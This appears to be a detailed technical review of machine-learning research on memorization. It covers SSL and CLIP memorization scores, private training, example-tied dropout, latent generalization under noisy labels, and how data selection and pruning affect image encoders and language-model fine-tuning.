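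The formal guarantee is also too weak to explain the fall in memorization. Take a classifier that labels an image correctly 10% of the time without training on it. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, a guarantee of ε = 8 limits its accuracy with the image in training only to

1 − 0.9 / 2,981 ≈ 99.97%.

The guarantee therefore permits almost complete memorization. SSLMem fell because of how the shortened gradients and the noise affected training. Small batches may have made this effect worse. The private training recipe uses very large batches, which dilute the noise, but CIFAR-10 has too few images for them.

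A poorly trained encoder also tends to have a low SSLMem score, since memorization grows during training. Researchers could test whether private training lowers the score beyond this effect by stopping an ordinary encoder's training when its accuracy reaches 54%. If its score were also about 0.18, private training would have reduced memorization no more than stopping early does.

Wang and colleagues' training curves suggest a gentler way to limit memorization, which is to stop training earlier. Accuracy levels off after a few hundred passes, but memorization keeps rising. Stopping when accuracy levels off would produce an encoder that memorizes less and is about as accurate, at least on CIFAR-10. The memorization added after that point seems unnecessary for probe accuracy.

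### More captions and noisy text in CLIP

*Captured by Captions* reports interventions that lowered CLIPMem, the memorization score for image-caption pairs, while accuracy rose. One trained on all five of COCO's captions for each image, using each caption for 20 of the 100 passes. Another added random noise to the text vectors during training, just before the model compares them with the image vectors. The noise levels below are standard deviations.

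| Training | CLIPMem | ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One caption, no noise | 0.438 | 63.11 ± 0.91% |
| Five captions | 0.423 | 64.88 ± 0.83% |
| Noise of 0.05 | 0.428 | 64.02 ± 1.12% |
| Noise of 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.34 ± 0.84% |
| Noise of 0.25 | 0.436 | 63.28 ± 0.79% |
| Noise of 0.30 | 0.447 | 61.50 ± 0.86% |
| Noise of 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.92 ± 1.03% |

These results contradict the claim that reducing memorization always reduces accuracy. Noise is the cleaner intervention because it adds no information, whereas five captions give the model more text to learn from. The captions don't have to come from people. Five captions written by GPT-3.5 gave a CLIPMem of 0.411 and an accuracy of 64.47%.

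CLIPMem fell by only 3% with five captions and 5% with noise of 0.15, while SSLMem fell by 41 to 65% under private training. The way the scores are scaled makes differences between models as small as those in CLIPMem unreliable. If each accuracy is an average of three runs, accuracy rose by about 2.5 standard errors with five captions and about 3.1 with noise.

Another result in the paper makes the gain from captions less certain. Picking one of the five captions at random in each pass gave an accuracy of 62.44%, slightly below the one-caption model. Over 100 passes, random selection uses each caption about 20 times, plus or minus 4, which is nearly the same training as using each exactly 20 times. It is hard to see why such a small difference in training would lower accuracy by 2.4 points. Perhaps the results vary more between runs than the standard deviations suggest.

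The researchers trained 11 models with noise levels from zero to 1.00, and ranking them by memorization (CLIPMem) gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by accuracy. The likely reason is that CLIPMem depends on how well a model handles pairs it hasn't trained on. Moderate noise seems to help the model learn links between images and text that apply to other pairs, which leaves less to memorize. Heavy noise obscures those links, so the model handles a pair well only if it trained on that pair.

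On this reading, the researchers improved general learning and memorization fell as a result; they didn't suppress memorization to see what happened to accuracy. Some of the lost memorization was probably harmful, since the most memorized pairs tend to have bad captions. The paper doesn't report separately how much the model still memorized rare pairs with good captions, which are the ones that matter for the long-tail theory.

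### Removing units from a trained encoder

In the localization study, Wang and colleagues intervened after training instead. They scored each unit of an encoder, meaning a neuron or a convolutional channel, by how strongly it responds to a single training image:

UnitMem = (highest − rest) / (highest + rest).

Here "highest" is the unit's average activation on augmented copies of the image that activates it most, and "rest" is its average activation on all other images. The score can be computed without a second encoder. For example, a unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

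They then zeroed 10% of the units in each layer of a small contrastive encoder trained on CIFAR-10. The table below shows the probe accuracies in percent, with the random row averaged over ten selections.

| Units removed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.44 | 78.22 | 69.12 |
| 10% with the highest UnitMem | 53.04 | 63.84 | 50.94 |
| 10% at random | 58.09 | 67.04 | 55.71 |
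| 10% with the lowest UnitMem | 62.58 | 72.26 | 59.26 |

Removing the high-scoring units lowered performance by 3 to 5 points more than removing random ones, including on two datasets the encoder had not trained on. As in the image removal tests, removing random units was enough to produce most of the total drop, 71% on CIFAR-10.

The result fits the view that memorization helps transfer, but UnitMem also measures how informative a unit is. A unit that responds equally to every image scores zero and can't help a probe tell images apart, so removing such units should do little harm whether or not memorization matters. A unit that detects checkerboards would score high if only one image in the set contained a checkerboard, even if the encoder had never trained on that image.

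Wang and colleagues checked that the score responds to memorization by training a single unit further on one image, which raised the unit's score from 0.754 to 0.826. They also computed scores on sets made up almost entirely of vehicles with wheels and still found units with high scores, so those units weren't just detecting wheels. Even with both checks, high-scoring units could still be detecting some rarer feature. The study also doesn't report whether pruning lowered SSLMem, and the experiment held memorization down only if it did.

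Changes to training also affect UnitMem. Private training lowered average UnitMem, although some units still scored high at ε = 8. Stronger weight decay lowered both UnitMem and probe accuracy. Stronger augmentation lowered UnitMem. Wang and colleagues suggest that it makes parts of different images, such as the wheels of two cars, look so similar that they activate the same unit.

They also tried to improve fine-tuning by using where memorization occurs. They transferred an encoder from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and fine-tuned three of its eight convolutional layers. Choosing the layers where memorization increased most gave 57.9% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the last three layers. The gap is about two standard errors. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that the memorized images were useful for STL-10, because fine-tuning overwrites some of what those layers contain.

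### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating memorization from the rest of learning. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them.

The first step was to find the channels that a trained network needed for each example by removing the most important one at a time until the prediction changed. The prediction changed after about 5 channels were removed for a mislabelled example and 16 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were scattered across the layers, so removing one layer's contribution would not remove the memorization.

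They then designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that directs memorization to a known place:

1. In each layer, a fixed share of the neurons stays active for every example. These are the generalization neurons.
2. Each training example also gets a small fixed set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. These are the memorization neurons.
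3. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorization neurons.

The shared neurons learn from every example, so they tend to pick up patterns common to many examples. An example's own neurons can store whatever is specific to it. The accuracies, in percent, before and after switching off the memorization neurons were as follows.

| Dataset | Wrongly labelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
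|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

Accuracy on the wrongly labelled images means agreement with the wrong label. The network forgot nearly all of those labels, and test accuracy didn't fall on any dataset. Having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the forgetting, because a network with ordinary dropout and a sparse network of similar size both still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

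The network also began to misclassify about 4,100 of the 45,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Maini and colleagues found that most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. So the network had trained on unusual valid images, lost much of its memory of them, and still did better on new images. Feldman's identity equates average memorization with the gap between training and test accuracy. By this measure, the average memorization score of the correctly labelled images fell from about 0.21 to 0.08.

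This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can do well with much less memorization, but it has two weaknesses. Forgetting 5,000 wrong labels should raise accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the net gain of 3.4 points could hide a loss from forgetting useful rare examples. With clean labels, accuracy might fall. The "before" figure may also be a poor baseline, because a new test image has no memorization neurons of its own. A fairer comparison would be the test accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the same data.

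Removing memorization after training also seems to work well for text. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* found that regularization was slow and ineffective, while fine-tuning was effective but needed a lot of compute. Methods that locate memorized information in the weights and remove it were faster and more effective.

### Good representations in networks that memorized wrong labels

Example-tied dropout builds a separation between memorization and generalization into the network before training starts. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a similar separation in classifiers trained in the usual way on partly random labels. Such a network can fit nearly all of its training labels and still do badly on new images, and they asked whether its internal representations are equally bad.

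For each class, they collected a layer's outputs for all training images with that label, whether or not the label was correct, and found the directions along which those outputs varied most. They then assigned each new image to the class whose directions lay closest to the layer's output for that image. This probe used the same corrupted labels that the network was trained on.

When the researchers replaced 80% of Fashion-MNIST's labels at random, the network classified about 25% of new images correctly. The probe got about 75% right using one of the same network's layers. They call this hidden ability latent generalization. It appeared in every combination of network and dataset they tried with 20 to 80% of labels randomized, except in ResNet-18 at 20%.

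A probe can succeed with such bad labels because boots are still the largest class among the images labelled "boot". A random replacement matches the true label one time in ten, so 28% of these images really are boots, and each of the other nine classes contributes about 8%. A probe that summarizes all of these images together can learn what boots have in common, whereas the network's output fits every image separately.

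In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) restored this ability to the network. They summarized each class by a single direction in the last hidden layer and replaced the output layer's weights with those directions. In most cases, accuracy on new images rose without further training. Accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share of labels that were correct, which suggests that the network had stopped reproducing most of the wrong ones. ResNet-18 was again an exception, because its later layers had no better latent generalization than the network itself.

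The follow-up also weakens a striking earlier result. On MNIST with 80% of labels randomized, the first kind of probe scored over 80% on a trained network that itself scored 34%. But the probe scored even higher on the same network with random weights. Some latent generalization therefore comes from the images and the probe, not from anything the network learned. The single-direction probe has this problem in only one of the combinations tested.

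A network can thus memorize thousands of wrong labels while its representations remain good enough to classify new images, so it is risky to judge an encoder by how much the whole network memorizes. We can't conclude from this whether memorizing unusual valid images improves representations, because random labels carry no useful information. Ketha and Ramaswamy also tested only networks trained with labels, and none were transformers.

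### What each method holds fixed

Each of these methods changes the training examples, some of what a self-supervised encoder learns from groups of similar examples, or both.

| Method | Same training examples? | What changes besides memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment penalty | Yes | Alignment of ordinary images |
| Private training | Yes | Learning from all images |
| Stopping earlier | Yes | Amount of training |
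| Five captions in CLIP | Same images, more text | Variety of text, and how often each bad caption appears |
| Noise on CLIP's text vectors | Yes | How well the model learns general links between images and text |
| Pruning units | Yes | Any other information in those units |
| Example-tied dropout | Yes | Number of active neurons |
| Replacing the output layer | Yes | How the network turns representations into labels |

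Example-tied dropout looks like the most promising method to adapt, because it needs labels only to measure the result. Researchers could tie a few channels to each image while pretraining a masked autoencoder, then switch those channels off afterwards. They would then have to check that SSLMem fell for the unusual images while alignment on ordinary images stayed the same. An encoder pretrained on the same images with ordinary dropout could serve as the control.

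If both encoders did equally well on datasets such as Food-101, the extra loss in the removal tests would probably come from missing data. If the encoder without its memorization channels did worse by about as much as an encoder pretrained without the unusual images, memorization would be the better explanation.

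## Do data-selection experiments agree that memorized examples are the most useful?

Data-selection experiments only partly support the idea that memorized examples are the most useful. They are the reverse of removal experiments, testing which examples to keep when we can train on only some of them. With labelled data, keeping the most memorized examples works better than keeping random ones when the dataset is large. With contrastive encoders, however, the best-controlled study found that it is better to keep typical images, which resemble many others.

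### Training on only the most memorized images

In an appendix experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a contrastive ResNet-50 encoder on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by SSLMem. They then retrained the encoder from scratch on only the highest-scoring images. The linear-probe accuracies have standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

| Images kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
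|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (all) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| 24,000 most memorized | 64.4 | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| 22,000 most memorized | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| 20,000 most memorized | 63.2 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| 16,000 most memorized | 61.8 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| 12,000 most memorized | 59.7 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that an encoder trained on the most memorized images can match or even outperform one trained on everything. The claim that it can match is reasonable, since dropping the 5,000 least memorized images lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points on any of the three datasets. The evidence that it can outperform is weak, because the largest gain in 15 comparisons was 1.1 points, with 24,000 images, which is about 1.4 standard errors if each accuracy averages three runs.

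The table has no random subsets of the same size, which is a bigger problem. An encoder trained on 20,000 random images might also have scored about 63%. So the experiment suggests that the least memorized fifth of the images can be removed with little loss, but not that the other four fifths are better than a random selection. The removal tests did include random deletion, but they used masked autoencoders.

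Less memorized images also matter when enough are removed. Dropping the 13,000 least memorized lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on STL-10.

Oddly, the full encoder does almost as well on CIFAR-100's hundred classes as on CIFAR-10's ten, although it never trained on CIFAR-100 images. By comparison, the contrastive encoders of Zhang and colleagues, each pretrained on the dataset it was tested on, scored 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. Something about the encoder or the probe in this experiment must have been unusual, so it would be good to see the experiment repeated before relying on its results.

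### Keeping typical images instead

*Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Joshi and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces a selection method called SAS and argues that contrastive learning benefits most from images whose augmented copies resemble those of many other images in the same class.

1. Sort the images into approximate classes. For CIFAR-100, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP representations with 1% of the labels. It was right only 70.8% of the time, but the selected subsets worked nearly as well as those based on the true classes.
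2. Use a separate encoder to measure the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every two images in a class.
3. Build the set of kept images *S* one image at a time, aiming for a high value of

F(*S*) = sum of *s*ᵢⱼ over all pairs with *j* kept and *i* not kept.

Among bicycles, the method kept standard views and dropped uncommon poses.

Joshi and Mirzasoleiman then trained contrastive encoders for 400 passes on subsets of different sizes. They drew the random subsets from the same approximate classes, so a difference in class balance can't explain the results. With SAS, they could discard 20% of CIFAR-100 and 40% of STL-10 and TinyImageNet without lowering probe accuracy. Encoders trained on SAS subsets scored more than 3 points higher than those trained on random subsets on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and up to 2 points higher on CIFAR-10. With BYOL, a view-matching method that uses no rival images, an encoder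 trained on 80% of STL-10 scored 2 points higher than one trained on all of it. The TinyImageNet result is less certain because they ran that experiment only once per subset size.

They also ranked CIFAR-100 images by how often a classifier trained with labels forgot them, meaning it classified them correctly and later got them wrong. Earlier work had found that the most frequently forgotten images are the most useful for supervised learning. For contrastive learning, training on a subset of those images worked significantly worse than training on a random subset, while training on the least forgotten images worked better than random.

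The theory behind SAS is less hostile to unusual images than these results suggest. It asks two things of the kept images, and each has its own bound. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the average distance between augmented copies of images *i* and *j*, *n* the number of images in the class, and *L* the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Then

added alignment error ≤ (constant / *n*) × sum over dropped *i* of (smallest *d*ᵢⱼ to any kept *j*),

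shift of the class average ≤ *L* × (average *d*ᵢⱼ between kept images and the whole class).

Dropping an isolated image worsens the first bound because no similar image remains, which is essentially the argument Wang and colleagues make for memorization. But keeping the image worsens the second bound, because it lies far from the rest of the class.

Another problem with the formula for F(*S*) is that it gives the same value if we swap the kept and dropped images, so it can favour opposite kinds of image at different subset sizes. Suppose a class has eight ordinary images, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and two unusual ones, with a similarity of 0.2 to every other image.

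| Images kept | F if the smaller group is two ordinary images | F if the smaller group is the two unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 11.6 (keep two ordinary) | 3.2 (keep two unusual) |
| 8 of 10 | 11.6 (drop two ordinary) | 3.2 (drop two unusual) |

The formula picks ordinary images when we keep only two, but when we keep eight, it drops two ordinary images and keeps both unusual ones, much as Wang and colleagues would. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman nevertheless report that their subsets were easier than random ones by two measures. This may be because real classes are not as simple as this example, or because their program differs from the formula. The forgetting experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the value of typical images than the formula is.

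### Can both findings be right?

Both results can be true, because neither study tested the other's ranking. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman didn't compute SSLMem, and their forgetting score depends on labels. Rankings from supervised networks and self-supervised encoders agree only weakly, so the images that a classifier forgets may not be the ones that an encoder memorizes. But SAS also gives low ranks to images that look unlike the rest of their class, which an encoder should memorize according to Wang and colleagues. I therefore think the disagreement is real, at least for contrastive learning.

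The training method could explain much of the disagreement. Contrastive learning pushes the representations of different images apart, which can hurt the encoder when an unusual image resembles another class. Masked autoencoders aren't trained to separate images this way, so unusual images might help them even if the same images hurt a contrastive encoder.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. They tried leaving difficult pairs out of the loss, and they also tried keeping those pairs and adjusting how the loss treats their similarity.

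| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Difficult pairs removed | Difficult pairs kept, loss adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.26% | 89.03% | 89.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 60.31% | 62.86% |
| STL-10 | 75.98% | 76.10% | 77.35% |
| TinyImagenet | 69.58% | 71.06% | 80.00% |

On every dataset, adjusting the loss worked better than removing these pairs, so the ordinary loss seems to have handled them badly. The gain of more than ten points on TinyImagenet is so much larger than the others that I want to see it replicated.

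A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train on four equally large subsets of the same 25,000 images, chosen by highest SSLMem score, lowest SSLMem score, SAS and random selection. Training both a contrastive encoder and a masked autoencoder on each subset would show whether the results depend on the training method.

### Hard examples when data is plentiful, easy ones when it is scarce

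Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the best rule for selecting labelled data depends on how much data there is to begin with. They analysed a linear classifier that learns from examples on either side of a flat boundary, where examples closer to the boundary are harder. Keeping the hardest examples works better than keeping random ones when the initial dataset is large, but worse when it is small. With a small dataset, keeping the easiest examples is better.

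A cruder learner shows why easy examples help when data is scarce. Suppose each example is a list of 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and we keep 100 of 200 examples. The learner multiplies each example by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to estimate the boundary's direction. If the kept examples lie at an average distance *m* from the boundary, the error on new data is roughly

arctan(√(199/100) / *m*) / 180°.

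| Examples kept | Average distance *m* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest half | 0.32 | 43% |
| Random half | 0.80 | 34% |
| Easiest half | 1.27 | 27% |

Easy examples indicate the right direction more clearly. With far more data, a learner that fits every example already has roughly the right direction, and examples near the boundary let it locate the boundary exactly.

Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a ResNet-18 on different amounts of CIFAR-10. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that either keep or drop each example. A slightly modified "keep hard" rule is optimal when data is ample, and "keep easy" is optimal when data is scarce.

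Label quality matters as well. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) simulated four combinations of scarce or plentiful data and accurate or inaccurate labels. A small set of hard examples beat the full dataset only when data was plentiful and the labels were accurate. They also tested selection on ImageNet, using labels predicted by another model. Keeping easy images was better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard images was better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The labeling model's training set and the quality of its labels changed together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

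The image-only removal tests used 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and at most 100,000 from ImageNet. If the ImageNet crossover applied to these tests, deleting the hardest images should have done relatively little harm, yet Wang and colleagues found an extra loss. The crossover may come earlier for masked autoencoders, or memorized images may not be hard in the theory's sense, because an encoder trained without labels has no class boundary for an image to be close to. The theory is therefore of little use for predicting how the extra loss would change in a larger self-supervised experiment.

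### Memorization scores on the full ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing labelled ImageNet images. Most methods that had worked on small datasets did poorly, but Feldman and Zhang's memorization score was among the best. Training on the 80% of images with the highest memorization scores gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, and better accuracy than training on a random selection. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's removal test and is the best evidence that memorized examples are worth keeping in a dataset of more than a million images.

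However, a much simpler score did equally well. Sorscher and colleagues clustered the representations from a self-supervised encoder and measured each image's distance from the nearest cluster centre. Keeping the most distant images matched or beat keeping the most memorized ones, as long as at least 70 to 80% of the data was kept. The distance score needs neither labels nor a comparison of models trained with and without each image. It measures how atypical an image is, so the memorization score may work only because memorized images tend to be rare, which is the same confound as in the removal tests.

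The study also found two practical problems that could affect removal tests. Every selection rule made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues partly rebalanced them. Errors in the ranking also limit how many examples can usefully be removed. In their theory, examples are ranked by difficulty using a preliminary classifier, whose boundary may be tilted away from the true one. With plenty of data and a tilt of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit rises to 46%. SSLMem rankings from a single pair of encoders are probably too noisy for aggressive selection. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that scores of this kind are unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

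In *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025), selection rules based on a classifier's loss performed significantly worse when the images were noisy. A high loss, like a high CLIPMem score, can mean that an example is informative or that it is corrupted.

### Which images help depends on the new task

A memorization score does not depend on how the encoder will be used. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, measured usefulness for particular tasks instead. They trained 7,540 models on ImageNet with random sets of classes missing and transferred each model to a new dataset. They defined a class's influence on a test image by comparing models pretrained with and without that class, much as Feldman and Zhang did for single training images.

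They then removed the classes with the most negative influence, pretrained again, and trained only a new final layer on each target dataset. The accuracies are averages of ten runs.

| Target dataset | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.41% | 87.59% | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 83.64% | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37% | 61.46% | 2.09 |
| Food | 56.19% | 56.85% | 0.66 |
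| Flowers | 82.92% | 82.89% | −0.03 |

Accuracy rose on ten of the eleven targets tested. These are the best results across different numbers of removed classes, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit, but the gains on Pets and CIFAR-10 are far too large to be explained by that. The classes that harmed transfer to CIFAR-10 included bookshops and jigsaw puzzles.

Many ImageNet classes with no obvious connection to CIFAR-10 were evidently useful for transfer to it. When Jain and colleagues kept only a hand-picked set of relevant classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 75.53%.

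The researchers also estimated the influence of individual images. The most helpful were often copies of test images, while the most harmful were typically mislabelled, ambiguous or misleading. For example, a picture of a flying lawnmower made the model worse at recognizing a similarly shaped aeroplane. Such an unusual picture would probably have a high memorization score, and it might well help on some other task.

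These models learned from labels, so the harm may come partly from forcing the network to separate ImageNet's classes. Sorscher and colleagues tested memorization and transfer more directly, though also with labels. They pretrained networks on the most memorized part of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Half of ImageNet was enough to match or exceed pretraining on all of it. They fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which may have made up for some of what the smaller pretraining set lacked.

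### Selection for language models

The recent language experiments mostly concern fine-tuning, and they don't favour memorized examples. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) removed between 10 and 40% of the most memorized examples before fine-tuning two models to write hardware code. Judged by how often the first attempt worked, removing about 10% was best for one model and 20% for the other. When the first model had five attempts, removing 30% was best. The study ranked examples by the probabilities a model gives to their least likely words, not by a leave-one-out score, so high-ranking examples need not be rare.

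*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) did include random removal, but it measured how much the model memorized, not how useful the examples were. A model fine-tuned on computer code memorized 3.71% of the sequences. Removing a random 10% of the data and fine-tuning again left the rate at 3.65%, while removing the 10% with the highest predicted risk of memorization cut it to 1.86%. Memorized sequences made up less than 4% of the data, so a perfect predictor would have placed all of them in the removed 10%. The remaining 1.86% must be sequences that the predictor missed or that the model memorized only after the others were removed, as in the onion effect.

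In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, a training method designed to limit memorization gave lower test loss and less memorization than selecting strings by difficulty. The comparison models trained mainly on the easiest, middle or hardest third of the strings, ranked by how well a reference model predicted them. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model but only a small test language, so it is weak evidence about pretraining on ordinary text.

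The choice of representation may matter more than any of these rules. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) found that changing the representation altered the set of selected examples more than changing the selection algorithm did. An example may have few neighbours in one encoder's representation and many in another's, so a selection experiment with a single encoder can't establish that an example is rare in general.
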